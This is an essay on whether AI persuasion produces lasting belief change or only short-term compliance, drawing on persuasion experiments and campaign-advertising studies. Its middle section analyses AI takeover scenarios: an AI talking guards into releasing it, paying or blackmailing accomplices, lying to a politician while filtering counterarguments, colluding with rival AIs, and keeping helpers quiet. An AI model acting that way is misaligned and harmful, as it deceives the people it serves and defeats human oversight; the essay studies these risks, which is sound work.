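# Short-term compliance and lasting belief change in optimized persuasion

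## What separates complying, agreeing, believing and acting?

Persuasion is the attempt to change what other people think or do by communicating with them. Recent studies of AI persuasion mostly ask volunteers to chat with a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, and then report what they think. Suppose a volunteer spends ten minutes arguing with a chatbot about whether their city should charge drivers to enter the centre. They start out opposed, rating their support at 40 out of 100, but at the end they type "you've convinced me" and move the rating to 70. A month later they are back at 40, and they have not written to a councillor, signed a petition or left the car at home.

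This person's rating on the day could be 70 in several different cases. They may have typed the sentence out of politeness or to end the conversation. They may have meant it, then forgotten the arguments or heard better ones from a neighbour. Or they may have kept believing it for three weeks but never acted on it.

A belief is something a person takes to be true, such as that the charge would cut traffic. An attitude is how far a person favours or opposes something, and researchers usually measure it with a rating. An intention is a plan to act, and behaviour is the act itself. Some textbooks define attitude more broadly. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human. Chapter 5* counts beliefs, emotion and behaviour as components of an attitude. The narrower definition is more useful for studying persuasion because it lets researchers ask whether people do what they say they favour.

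Compliance means doing or saying what is asked without coming to believe it is right. Lasting belief change is a change in belief that remains weeks or months later, without the persuader present and after the person has heard the other side. Plenty of agreement is neither, as with the volunteer who sincerely agreed with the chatbot on the day but later returned to their earlier view.

### Kelman's three processes

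In *Compliance, identification, and internalization* (1958), the social psychologist Herbert Kelman worked out the classic version of this distinction. He began by asking whether a message had produced only public conformity or private acceptance as well. He thought nobody could predict people's later actions without knowing this. He ended up with three processes instead of two, because cases such as religious conversion and "brainwashing" fitted neither description. The converts did believe, but their belief depended heavily on outside support.

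In compliance, as Kelman defines it, a person accepts influence to get a favourable reaction from someone, such as a reward, approval or escape from punishment. In identification, they accept it to establish or maintain a relationship that is part of how they see themselves, such as a follower's with a leader or a member's with a group. In internalization, they accept it because the new view or action fits values they already hold. Kelman's "compliance" is a little narrower than the everyday sense, which also covers going along out of tiredness.

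In *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, a retrospective on his own work, Kelman (2006) predicts when behaviour produced by each of the three processes will persist after the persuader leaves. Behaviour based on compliance appears only while the persuader can observe it, directly or indirectly. Behaviour based on identification doesn't need an observer, but it appears only when the relationship with the persuader is on the person's mind. Internalized behaviour no longer depends on the persuader and tends to appear whenever the relevant values come up, though other values or the demands of the situation can override it. People also drop an internalized view when they come to see a better way of serving the same values.

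Kelman tested this on Black first-year college students, who each heard one of four taped interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. One speaker seemed to have power over rewards and punishments, another seemed attractive, a third seemed credible, and a control speaker seemed none of these. The students then filled in three questionnaires: one while the speaker was watching and on their minds, one while the speaker was on their minds but not watching, and one while the speaker was neither. Students who had heard the powerful speaker showed opinion change only when the speaker was watching. Those who had heard the attractive speaker showed it only when the speaker was on their minds, and those who had heard the credible speaker showed it on all three questionnaires.

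That result is clear, but it is more about whether a change depends on the persuader than whether it lasts for months. Kelman also wrote that he never ran the systematic series of experiments he had planned for the model. The three processes are therefore safer to treat as useful terms with some experimental support than as a tested theory of how long persuasion lasts.

A chatbot in a study can do little to reward or punish participants, and it can't observe them after the chat window closes. Any compliance with it probably comes mostly from politeness or a wish to please the researchers. If the chatbot persuades by giving facts and reasons, its influence looks more like that of the credible speaker on Kelman's tape. But a person can sincerely accept a credible argument and still forget it, and Kelman's model barely addresses forgetting.

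### How a persuasion experiment works

The usual experiment compares ratings before and after a conversation. In a large recent experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked each participant to rate one of ten UK policy proposals on three items, each scored from 0 to 100, and averaged the scores. Software then randomly assigned participants either to a text conversation with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, or to a control group that chatted with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Afterwards everyone answered the three items again.

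The effect, in percentage points, is the persuaded group's average final rating minus the control group's, statistically adjusted for each person's starting rating.

$$\Delta_0 = \bar{Y}_{\text{persuaded}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{control}}$$

In the first two of these experiments, the AI systems' effect was about 14 points. An average like this can come from small shifts in many people or large shifts in a few, so it also helps to count how many people changed sides. Of the participants who initially opposed the proposal they discussed with an AI, 48 percent ended up supporting it.

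Some researchers contact the same people again at time $t$ and repeat the subtraction, which gives an effect $\Delta_t$. Retention is the ratio $\Delta_t/\Delta_0$. If the effect is 10 points on the day and 4 points a month later, retention is 40 percent.

The control group matters because ratings also change for reasons other than persuasion. People answer differently the second time they see a question, and any pleasant chat might make them more agreeable. These influences affect both groups, so the subtraction removes them. Participants may also change their answers because they guess what the researcher wants. The subtraction does not remove this demand effect, because only the persuaded group has just spent a quarter of an hour hearing one side.

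The timing of the first rating can also matter. In experiments on conspiracy theories, participants often write out their reasons for a belief before rating it, and the writing alone can expose gaps in those reasons. *Just the Facts* (2026) therefore included a version in which people rated the belief before explaining it, and a control group that discussed an unrelated topic, such as cats versus dogs.

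The same subtraction works for actions. In a further experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and measured how much of it they donated to Save the Children. But even a real choice can be a poor guide to what someone values. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had chatbots steer shoppers towards particular books, then let the shoppers keep the book they picked or swap it for a dollar. The chatbots influenced which book people picked but did not reliably change whether they preferred it to the dollar. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, depending on the condition, and the differences could be due to chance.

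### Why most studies stop at the first rating

The reasons for not following people up are mostly practical. It takes weeks and a second payment, and many people do not come back. Hackenburg and colleagues got new ratings from 2,782 of the roughly 4,000 people in their attitude experiments. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) invited 2,545 Italian adults to talk with a chatbot once a week for four weeks, and 814 completed all four sessions.

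If an effect shrinks over time, researchers need a larger sample to detect it later, which adds to the cost of the study. The required sample size grows with the inverse square of the effect, so detecting an effect 40 percent as large takes about six times as many people. For someone who only wants to know which of two prompts persuades better, a same-day rating seems good enough, provided the prompt that does better that day also does better later, which few studies check.

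Even before chatbots, persuasion studies rarely measured whether a change of opinion was followed by a change in behaviour. In *Behavioral Support for Opinion Change*, Festinger (1964) searched for studies that related the two and, with help from many colleagues, found three. He doubted the relevance of one and had to re-analyse the data from another.

Researchers on AI persuasion often acknowledge the limitation. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of manipulative chatbot conversations with 1,035 participants, collected ratings immediately after the interaction. According to its discussion section, these ratings cannot separate durable revision from "transient compliance". *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) followed behaviour for one week. Outcome measures also vary considerably between studies. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled seven studies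 whose measures included attitude change, intentions, compliance rates and people's own judgements of how effective a message was. These measures are not interchangeable because, as Carrillo and colleagues point out, a person can find an argument compelling without changing their stance, or report that it influenced them without acting on it.

Wardle, Brown and Scales (July 2026) raised a more thorough objection in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*. They argue that research on chatbots that counter false beliefs has mostly reduced persuasion to a message producing a short-term change in attitude between two surveys. Communication scholars have long preferred to treat persuasion as a process that unfolds over time and includes behaviour, sustained revision of beliefs and changed habits of seeking information.

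Wardle and colleagues rely mainly on transcripts from the "DebunkBot" study, a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which a chatbot tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Average belief fell, but Wardle and colleagues found considerable resistance among the people most invested in their theory. One complained of talking to "a pile of wires and electrical impulses". Such people might leave more convinced than before, and the average might not show it. Wardle and colleagues also note that a trial normally holds the treatment fixed, whereas here the chatbot produced 1.4 million words from one paragraph of instructions, with different text for every participant. They would keep randomized trials for detecting effects and add repeated measurements, follow-up interviews and checks on whether people verify what a chatbot tells them.

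The criticism of short-term measurement seems right for most of the literature, but DebunkBot is an odd example because Costello and colleagues re-contacted their participants two months later. Transcripts also cannot show whether a belief lasted, because they end with the conversation. The best tool for that is still a randomized trial with a later rating and a real action added. Hackenburg and colleagues did roughly this in September 2026, five to ten months after the attitude conversations, and found that most of the original effect had disappeared.

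### What is the search scored on?

A common argument for expecting AI to become a powerful manipulator goes as follows. A system that has learned from enough human conversation can predict how a given person will react to a given message. It can also write a great many candidate messages at almost no cost. So it can search: generate candidates, predict the reaction to each, and send the one with the best prediction. In symbols, it picks

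$$m^{*} = \arg\max_{m \in M} \hat{S}(m, p)$$

where $M$ is the set of candidates, $p$ is what the system knows about the person and the conversation so far, and $\hat{S}$ is the predicted score. A better model of people makes $\hat{S}$ more accurate and more computing power makes $M$ larger, so as AI improves, the argument concludes, manipulation improves with it.

Simple versions of this already exist. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used 56,283 political conversations to train a reward model, which here predicts how persuasive a reply will be. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one that the reward model rated most persuasive. This added 2.3 percentage points to the persuasive effect of two open-source models, and about 0.6 points to that of commercial models that their developers had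 already trained extensively.

The argument leaves open what $S$ is and when it is measured. Here $S$ was the rating at the end of the same session. A follow-up after a month included only some participants from the first experiment, which did not yet use the reward model, so it cannot show whether the extra points lasted.

A same-session rating is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the quantity of interest. Under Goodhart's law, a proxy tends to stop tracking its target once it is optimized. If the messages that change ratings most today also have the largest effects months later, a search based on today's ratings will find them. Otherwise, a more powerful search may only become better at getting people to say they are convinced.

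Kelman found a gap of this sort in his doctoral research, published in 1953. He gave seventh-grade students a message about comic books that went against their views, then asked them to write essays giving their own opinion. He pushed one group hard to support the message, with firm instructions and an assured reward, and left another much freer. The students under pressure wrote the most conforming essays, but the freer students changed their attitudes more on separate before-and-after questionnaires. Which method looked more effective therefore depended on the measure used.

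Ratings in AI experiments are closer to Kelman's questionnaires than to his essays, since participants do not earn more by agreeing. The gap is therefore probably narrower, but it could still be large enough to matter. Participants can usually tell which answer the chatbot was arguing for, and someone can give a sincere rating but no longer hold the view a month later.

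## What would an AI takeover need people to do, and for how long?

In an AI takeover scenario, an AI system with goals its developers did not intend gains control that people cannot take back. Writers often expect such a system to manipulate people to gain that control. Whether those people's beliefs would have to stay changed for months depends on what the system needs them to do.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote one of the best-known scenarios in *Cognitive Superpowers*, a chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He lists six abilities that would help an AI gain power, including "social manipulation", which a confined AI could use to persuade its guards to let it out. An AI could also use it to recruit human support and to persuade states and organisations to adopt some course of action. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, points out that these abilities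 count as superpowers only if they substantially exceed those of the rest of civilisation combined.

Bostrom's scenario has four phases. Researchers build an AI that can improve itself, it improves until it is far more capable than people, it prepares in secret, and then it acts in the open. The AI would manipulate people mainly in the secret phase, when it hides its abilities from its programmers, may need to persuade someone to give it internet access, and needs some way to act in the physical world. But instead of persuading people, it could get out by hacking, take over robots and automated laboratories, or earn money and pay for services. By the last phase it builds its own machines and no longer needs people. Bostrom offers these details only as illustration and warns against fixating on them.

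In an AI takeover, influence over a person has to last until they have done their part and nobody can undo it. That could take a minute or ten years, depending partly on how soon the AI can replace human help. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in the reading-group guide, doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence and a human to a human and a mouse, but Davis asks whether an elephant and a mouse might be a better comparison. If Davis is right, the AI would depend on people for much longer and would have to keep more of them cooperating.

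### One act by someone with access

Bostrom thinks a single "pliable accomplice" would probably be enough to complete the secret phase. He illustrates this with a scenario by the AI risk writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In it, an AI designs molecules, orders them from commercial laboratories and needs at least one person to handle the delivery. The AI can pay, blackmail or fool this person. Bostrom adds that finding someone gullible and getting them to follow simple instructions takes no more than human skill.

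An AI could pay or blackmail someone into making a delivery without changing their beliefs about what is right. Tricking them would require giving them a false belief, but only about what the delivery is for, and it would make no difference if they discovered the truth a day after making it.

A guard who has resolved to refuse is harder to persuade. Yudkowsky (2002) devised the AI-box game for people who thought an AI on a sealed computer would be harmless because they would never agree to release it. One player plays the AI and the other plays a gatekeeper who can let it out. They type to each other in private for at least two hours. The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none, and collects a small payment for holding out. The AI player may not offer real money or favours, and cannot win by a trick because the gatekeeper must freely choose to release the AI.

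Yudkowsky played the AI twice in 2002, for $10 and $20, and won both games. In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he describes three more games, played after people offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won one and lost two. He calls the results strictly anecdotal. The players agree to keep their conversation secret, so outsiders can't check how he did it. The gatekeepers also knew they were talking to a human and that letting him "out" would harm nobody. But a real AI could be much more capable than Yudkowsky and might have months to try.

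The rules also remove most of what might undo the effects of a persuasive conversation. If a gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player announces that the week has passed and carries on. Gatekeepers also can't consult real friends. This is reasonable for a test of whether a guard would open the door, since regret the next morning would come too late. But we can't tell from the three wins whether the gatekeepers' beliefs changed for longer than an evening.

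### Doing something without coming to believe in it

A bet in June 2025 is a clearer example of an act without a change of conviction. That April, an update had briefly made ChatGPT flatter its users, which started an argument about superhuman persuasion. Yudkowsky suggested, apparently as a joke, that someone test this by opening a prediction market, where people bet on an outcome, and settling it as "no" unless an AI persuaded them to settle it as "yes". The newsletter writer for Manifold, a play-money prediction site, opened one but asked its human users to do the persuading. The writer promised to try very hard to settle on "no", and later said that outcome had seemed about 80 percent likely at the start.

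Threats of bad ratings, offers of play money and cat pictures all failed. Pledges to charity worked better. They came to about $4,000, though the writer guessed that users might have given half of it anyway. One user, who had a side bet against his own son, also sent long messages every day that alternated between aggressive and friendly, many of them apparently written with AI. He then met the writer in person and was pleasant company. After a last evening of pledges and pleas, the writer chose "yes".

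The market was only about its own outcome, so the writer had no wider belief to adopt. "Yes" became the more attractive choice. In Kelman's terms this looks mostly like compliance, because the writer acted for the sake of the donations and other people's reactions. The influence had to last only until the writer settled the market.

Some readers thought the experiment revealed little. One argued that if anyone with $4,000 could buy the result, it measured the writer's price, and that a more stubborn person would have drawn the opposite conclusion. The writer accepted that the bar could have been higher, and admitted that refusing to budge would have made the exercise pointless, which is itself a motive for giving in. The same reader objected to the writer's conclusion that AI was not yet a superhuman persuader, because the test had not compared humans with an AI, and an AI with a budget could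 also have offered a bribe. The writer replied that it would then be unclear whether the AI or the money had persuaded the person.

The critics are right that the case can't show how easily other people would give in, or how persuasive an AI would be. The conclusion about AI is also out of date, since Hackenburg and colleagues have found that AI out-persuades expert humans in text conversations. But one case is enough to show that a person can do what they had resolved not to do and keep the same convictions. If a takeover depends on one act, it also doesn't matter whether the AI persuades the person or bribes them.

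### Months of secret help

Bostrom also mentions human collaborators who serve as the AI's "legs and hands". He doesn't say how long the AI would need them, but building or buying things in secret could plausibly take months, and the helpers would have to keep cooperating and keep quiet during that time.

This help still does not require belief. Kelman found that compliance lasts while the persuader can observe the person. Unlike a chatbot in an experiment, an AI in daily contact with its helpers could keep watching and paying them.

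The weak point is betrayal. Suppose each helper has a chance $h$ of giving the plan away in any month, independently of the others. The chance that $n$ helpers keep the secret for $T$ months is

$$P = (1-h)^{nT}$$

If each helper has a 2 percent chance, $h$, of revealing the secret in any month, one helper has a 78 percent chance of keeping it for a year, but ten helpers have only a 9 percent chance of all keeping it. The 2 percent is invented, and real helpers would influence each other, but the calculation shows why a plan that needs few people for a short time is much safer for the AI. Belief in the cause would probably lower $h$, because a helper who works for money may sell the secret to someone who pays more.

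Attachment could have a similar effect. The online essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI would not need to be vastly more persuasive than people to gain power. In a comment, one reader described several talented people who are attached to a likeable AI and coordinate to increase its influence, perhaps without being asked. The reader thought that even five people who trusted each other through the AI would be formidable, but doubted that such a group would be easy to assemble, because the young technical professionals who would be most useful seemed unusually resistant to falling for chatbots. In Kelman's terms, this kind of attachment is identification, which lasts as long as the relationship is on the person's mind.

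### Officials who rely on an AI adviser

The January 2026 post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical politician whose AI adviser is nearly always right. The politician once dismissed its concerns about an infrastructure bill, and the state ended up spending $40 million on emergency repairs. The AI then sets out to convince the politician, falsely, that a longtime human adviser is disloyal. Over a month, a think-tank report, a flood of emails from constituents and a remark by the chief of staff all seem to support this claim, and all trace back in some way to the AI. When the politician asks for counterarguments, the AI gives the weakest ones it can find.

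The politician has to believe something false, at least enough to act on it, but the belief is narrow and has to last only until the human adviser has gone. The persuader also never leaves, so it can keep supporting the belief, whereas a belief measured in a follow-up survey has to last without that support. The post's author doubts that such an AI could convince people that 1 + 1 = 3, or that it would need to.

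The author argues that the lie could survive the wronged adviser's protests because the AI also chooses and summarises what the politician reads, and because people often keep false beliefs when others try to correct them. Tobacco executives, for example, long maintained that smoking was safe. A rival AI might expose the lie, but it might also collude with the first AI or never be in a position to see the lie. Officials who distrusted their AIs would work more slowly and lose out to those who trusted them.

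The tobacco example is weaker than it looks because the executives profited from the position they maintained, whereas a politician loses by dismissing a loyal adviser and so has a reason to check first. The scenario assumes that AIs collude with each other and that the government has taken no precautions. The author suggests precautions such as placing AIs with conflicting goals where they can catch each other's lies, and not letting copies of one AI share a large memory across government.

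A reader also objected that human technical advisers often have their own agendas, and democracies have survived them. The reader expected AI advisers to pose a similar problem unless events became so hard to follow that leaders had to defer on almost everything, which the reader would not call persuasion. The author replied that human advisers have reached few decision-makers, who still did most of the thinking themselves, while an AI could take over much of that thinking for many officials at once and so would not need exceptional persuasive skill. The reader agreed that officials would be strongly tempted to defer to such capable AIs, but still would not call that persuasion.

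The reader is mostly right about the word "persuasion". The lie about the human adviser is persuasion in the ordinary sense, but it works because of the good advice that came before it. This also matters for the previous section's argument about search. The politician disliked the warning about the infrastructure bill at the time, but it helped build trust. A system that chose each message for its immediate score might never have given that warning.

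*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* calls leaders of AI companies the first and most obvious targets, because they tend to expect good outcomes from AI and to think well of what they have built. An AI that controlled such a company through its chief executive could reach nearly a billion chatbot users and would help write code that runs almost everywhere. The writer Rob Reid considers the same target in a thought experiment, *An "Observatory" For a Shy Super AI*. He thinks some of these leaders would need help along "quite an intellectual journey", since many of them took AI safety seriously. Lasting belief change looks much more necessary for a chief executive than for the politician, because a chief executive makes relevant decisions for years, surrounded by colleagues who may argue for the opposite.

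### A mass movement

AI persuasion could also do damage by strengthening ideologies, even if no AI has plans of its own. Political and religious movements could use AI to choose what their members read, chat with possible recruits and coach human persuaders. The movements with the most data and money would improve their tools fastest. On this view, the likely result is fewer, stronger ideologies that people find harder to leave. The change would probably be gradual and fairly modest, but it could make societies worse at noticing and solving problems, including risks from AI.

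Small effects could matter a great deal for a movement because converts recruit other people. If each person passes an idea to 10 percent more people, the twentieth round of sharing reaches almost seven times as many people as it otherwise would. But people have to keep believing the idea long enough to pass it on, so an effect that disappears within days would add much less. A movement also faces more opposition than a lone accomplice, because its rivals can use the same persuasion tools.

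*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* describes an AI that backs several ambitious people at once, drops those who fail and helps the others take over a country. The essay points out that twentieth-century dictators could order their subjects to build weapons and infrastructure, which would be enough for an AI that planned to replace people later. Such a regime needs committed supporters, at least at first, but most of its subjects only need to obey. The essay predicts that AI surveillance will make obedience easier to enforce.

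The essay rates the chances of converting ordinary adults lower. It says religions have grown largely through births and conquest because adults already hold competing ideas that are hard to replace. It suggests that an AI could target children instead, but this would presumably take a decade or more. It also cites "AI psychosis", in which people become deluded in long conversations with chatbots and sometimes wreck their lives, as evidence that AI can already manipulate some people. The essay acknowledges that these people are probably more mentally ill than average. Their cases show that a chatbot can have an extreme effect on a few people, but not that it could build a disciplined movement.

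### Failing to resist

Some routes to takeover mainly require people to do nothing. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, which is about small groups of humans using AI to seize power, notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. The soldiers who stay in barracks don't have to support the coup. They may be afraid or unsure who is winning, and their fear or doubt has to last only until the new rulers are in control.

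The slower version of a takeover begins with ordinary business decisions. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano says the most likely route to catastrophe is that society deploys AI systems extremely broadly and many of them then fail at the same time. Companies and governments could hand work to these systems because they are cheap and useful, without anyone having to persuade them to do so.

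An AI that still needed human workers might have to do more. Another reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* asked what a very persuasive AI would do with power if it still needed people to run the economy. Someone answered that it would convince everyone that researchers had solved AI safety, speed up robot production, and take over once the robots could do the work. That plan would require a false belief to survive years of public argument. A less demanding version would only require that the public stay divided about the danger and that no government stop the robots.

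These scenarios rarely include numbers or durations. Entries in italics are inferences from what each role involves, and the others come from the texts.

| Role | How many people | How long influence must hold | Belief or compliance | Counter-persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One act by a person with access | Probably one | *Minutes to days* | Compliance, for pay or under threat, or a false cover story | *Little, unless the person is on guard or has to consult others* |
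| Secret cooperation | One, or a small team | *Weeks to years* | *Compliance can be enough, but belief or attachment makes betrayal less likely* | *Little from outside while the secret holds* |
| Deference by leaders | A few leaders and their staff | About a month for one lie; *years for a company head* | Trust in the AI and a narrow false belief; *wider conviction for a company head* | Colleagues, injured parties and perhaps other AIs, though the AI filters what leaders see |
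| Mass movement | *Thousands to millions* | *Years to decades* | *Belief among the core, compliance among the rest* | Heavy, from rival movements with similar tools |
| Failure to resist | *Most of those who could intervene* | *Hours in a coup, years in a gradual handover* | *Neither; doubt, fear or indifference is enough* | *Warnings from anyone who notices* |

### Would society push back?

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* began as an answer to a friend of its author, who thought there is "mostly an efficient market for power". In an efficient market, traders quickly find and remove any easy profit. The friend argued that people likewise adapt and resist when they see someone gaining unusual influence, so nobody can break into a society as a hacker breaks into a computer. A similar point came up in the reading group on Bostrom's book. When someone imagined an AI that came to dominate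 the stock market, another member replied that governments would close the market before they tolerated it.

The essay argues that a superintelligence could take power because Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon did. Luck helped them, but an AI could wait for a crisis, help cause one, or back many candidates at once. These examples show that societies sometimes fail to resist, but not how often, because most people with such ambitions fail, as the essay acknowledges. Lenin spent years failing before a war gave him his chance, and an AI that had to wait that long would also give people years to notice it.

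Pushback is most likely against a mass movement, which has to recruit in public. This happened on a small scale in the prediction market, where some users worked harder for "no" as others pushed harder for "yes". One critic replied that pressure can also build on itself, as when one person urges a friend to drink and soon the whole group is chanting. People have much less chance to react to a single act by a guard or an accomplice, because it may be over before anyone else hears about it.

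Quiet influence over leaders falls between these cases. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* describes a chief executive who uses an AI to gain power, partly by manipulating the media. A reader objected that it is hard to shift the balance of power very far without the losers noticing, so the AI would end up doing fairly blatant things and covering them up. The author replied that the AI in the story was superhuman at politics. This reply makes the story consistent but assumes the ability the reader was questioning.

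## How quickly does ordinary persuasion fade?

Researchers studied how quickly persuasion fades long before chatbots existed. Much of the best evidence comes from American election campaigns, where candidates spend heavily on messages and pollsters can question voters every day. In these studies, the effects often halve within days and some disappear completely, but a few last for months.

### Television advertising

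In January 2006, Rick Perry was running for re-election as governor of Texas, and his campaign let researchers control part of its advertising. The researchers randomly chose when his adverts would start and how many would run in 18 media markets (areas that share local television stations). The main advert showed landscapes and ordinary Texans while Perry talked about pride in the state. Interviewers phoned about 1,000 registered voters a day and asked about the candidates without mentioning the adverts.

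Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011), in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, found strong effects that soon disappeared. According to *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomized trials, the adverts raised Perry's standing by 4.73 percentage points in the weeks when they ran. Their effect on the following week's opinions was −0.17 points, effectively zero.

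Comparing whole weeks can't show how fast an effect shrinks within a week. *How Quickly We Forget* (Hill, Lo and colleagues, 2013) used daily data instead. It was an observational study of about 12,000 people whom pollsters had interviewed before the 2000 presidential election. The researchers worked out which adverts had run in each person's area in the six weeks before the interview. An advert from the day of the interview had 38 times as much effect, per viewing, as one from the previous six weeks. The adverts had no clear effect on the 7 percent of people who never watched television news, which suggests that the pattern comes from television.

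Hill and colleagues estimated that a presidential advert loses half its effect in about four days. Between 5 and 10 percent of the effect remained after six weeks. In the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House of Representatives, adverts lost half their effect in only one or two days, and the researchers found almost no sign of an effect after five days.

The adverts with the largest immediate effects also faded fastest. Hill and colleagues estimate that a day of running two adverts to the opponent's one was worth about 2.5 points on the same day in the 2006 races, but only 0.5 points in the presidential race. Same-day polls would therefore have made the 2006 adverts seem five times as powerful, even though the effects that survived from six weeks of advertising added up to nearly the same total, 2.6 points in the 2006 races and 2.9 points in the presidential race.

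A short-lived effect can still decide an election if it comes just before the vote. Hill and colleagues analysed actual votes in 2000 and found that adverts from the day before the election had about 28 times as much impact per viewing as earlier ones. They conclude that votes in smaller races can be "rented" but not bought. Meg Whitman spent $140 million on her 2010 campaign for governor of California, mostly on summer advertising, while her opponent spent $25 million. She led until mid-September, when he began to spend, and then lost by a wide margin.

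### Letters, calls and visits

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 field experiments on campaign advertising and voter contact and added nine of their own, mostly on door-to-door canvassing. Their best estimate is that contact in the last two months before a general election persuades about one voter in 800.

We can learn little about fading from most of those experiments because there was no effect to fade. The few useful ones reached people earlier and measured their opinions more than once. When campaigns contacted people more than two months before the election and researchers measured the result immediately, the average effect was 2.1 points, or 3.2 without one study whose seven kinds of advertising had no clear effect. Later measurements averaged −0.6 points. In Ohio in late August 2016, canvassers increased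 support for a Senate candidate by roughly 6 points, but the effect was gone by election day. In another study, letters about candidates for a state legislature had an effect of 3 points at first and none closer to the election. The same letters sent late had no clear effect even at first.

These later estimates are imprecise. For the Texas adverts, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −3 to 2.6 points, so an effect of a couple of points could have lasted undetected. The effect also faded less in one election where party labels could not guide voters, the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia. Canvassing there had an effect of 11 points after a week and 9 points after about five weeks, though the second estimate could be due to chance.

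### Effects that lasted

Volunteers and staff from two LGBT organisations went door to door in Miami after the county had banned discrimination against transgender people. Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably reducing transphobia*, tested whether their conversations with voters reduced prejudice against transgender people. They recruited 1,825 voters for what looked like an unrelated series of online surveys, then randomly assigned each household to a conversation about transgender people or one about recycling. Canvassers found 501 of these voters at home.

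The main conversation took about ten minutes. The canvasser asked for the voter's views, showed a video with arguments on both sides, and asked about a time when other people had judged the voter for being different. The canvasser then encouraged the voter to see how that experience might resemble a transgender person's. Voters who had this conversation felt about 10 points warmer towards transgender people, on a scale from 0 to 100, than those who had talked about recycling. They remained more accepting in surveys after three days, three weeks, six weeks and three months.

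The effect on support for the anti-discrimination law is less clear. The first two surveys found no effect. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the recycling group did not know the word "transgender", so they defined it from the third survey onwards. That survey found a difference of 0.36 points between the groups on a scale from −3 to 3. They then showed everyone an advert attacking such laws. Support fell in both groups, but a difference of 0.40 points remained. By three months the advert's effect had gone, but the groups still differed by 0.30 points. The last two differences would have narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance in a test that did not assume the direction of the effect in advance.

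Reading can have lasting effects too. For *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) recruited 3,567 people online and gave most of them one of five published opinion pieces, each arguing for a libertarian position such as a flat income tax. Those who read a piece moved towards its position by 0.4 to 0.9 points on a seven-point scale. About half of this effect remained at both ten and thirty days. A second sample of 2,181 journalists, congressional staff and other professionals moved less, but part of their change also remained after ten days.

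Coppock and colleagues estimate that an opinion piece costs between 50 cents and $3 for each mind it changes. They base this estimate on agreement immediately after reading, so the cost of a change that lasts ten days would be roughly double. They also warn that participants read the piece without the rest of the newspaper or an opposing view, so the effect on ordinary readers is probably smaller.

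Neither result guarantees that the method's effects will last on another subject. *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes?* describes a similar conversation about reducing the number of people in jail. Support for doing so was higher a week later, but the effect held up less well after people heard a counter-message and after six months.

### Formulas for fading

The simplest model assumes that an effect loses the same fraction of its remaining size every day:

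$$\Delta_t = \Delta_0 e^{-\lambda t}$$

Here $\Delta_0$ is the immediate effect, $t$ is the number of days since then, and $\lambda$ is the rate of decay. The half-life is $\ln 2/\lambda$, or about $0.69/\lambda$. This model fits the opinion pieces badly. Their effect halved in ten days, so the model predicts that an eighth of it would remain after thirty days, but about half remained.

A better description has a part that fades and a part that stays:

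$$\Delta_t = \Delta_0\left[r + (1-r)e^{-\lambda t}\right]$$

The share of the effect that stays, $r$, is about one half for the opinion pieces and close to zero for the Texas adverts. "Stays" here means only that the effect was still present at the last measurement, which was after thirty days for the opinion pieces.

Researchers need at least two follow-ups to distinguish the two models. If half of an effect remains after ten days, the effect could be halving every ten days, in which case less than 1 percent will remain after three months. Or it could have reached its permanent level, in which case half will still remain.

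Even daily data may not settle the shape of the curve. Hill and colleagues borrowed several formulas from research on how people forget simple facts and words, and fitted them to the 2000 presidential adverts. Their estimates imply these shares of an advert's effect remaining:

| Formula for the share remaining | After 1 day | After 7 days | After 42 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential: $e^{-0.071t}$ | 93% | 61% | 5% |
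| Weibull: $e^{-0.494\sqrt{t}}$ | 61% | 27% | 4% |
| Power: $(t+1)^{-0.616}$ | 65% | 28% | 10% |

The three formulas fit the data almost equally well. Hill and colleagues prefer the second and third because a simpler comparison of recent adverts with older ones also showed a fast drop followed by a slow one. But the half-life is about two days under the power formula and ten or eleven under the exponential, so their main estimate of four days is rough.

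### Why does the effect shrink?

The most obvious cause is forgetting. Someone who supports a road charge because of three facts they heard on Monday may stop supporting it once they forget those facts. But people can also forget the facts and keep the opinion. Hill and colleagues describe an experiment from the 1990s in which people read the policy positions of invented candidates, and later tried to recall the positions and rated the candidates. The ratings reflected everything people had read, including what they could no longer recall. They had apparently kept a running judgement as they read, which psychologists call online processing, and stored it separately from the details.

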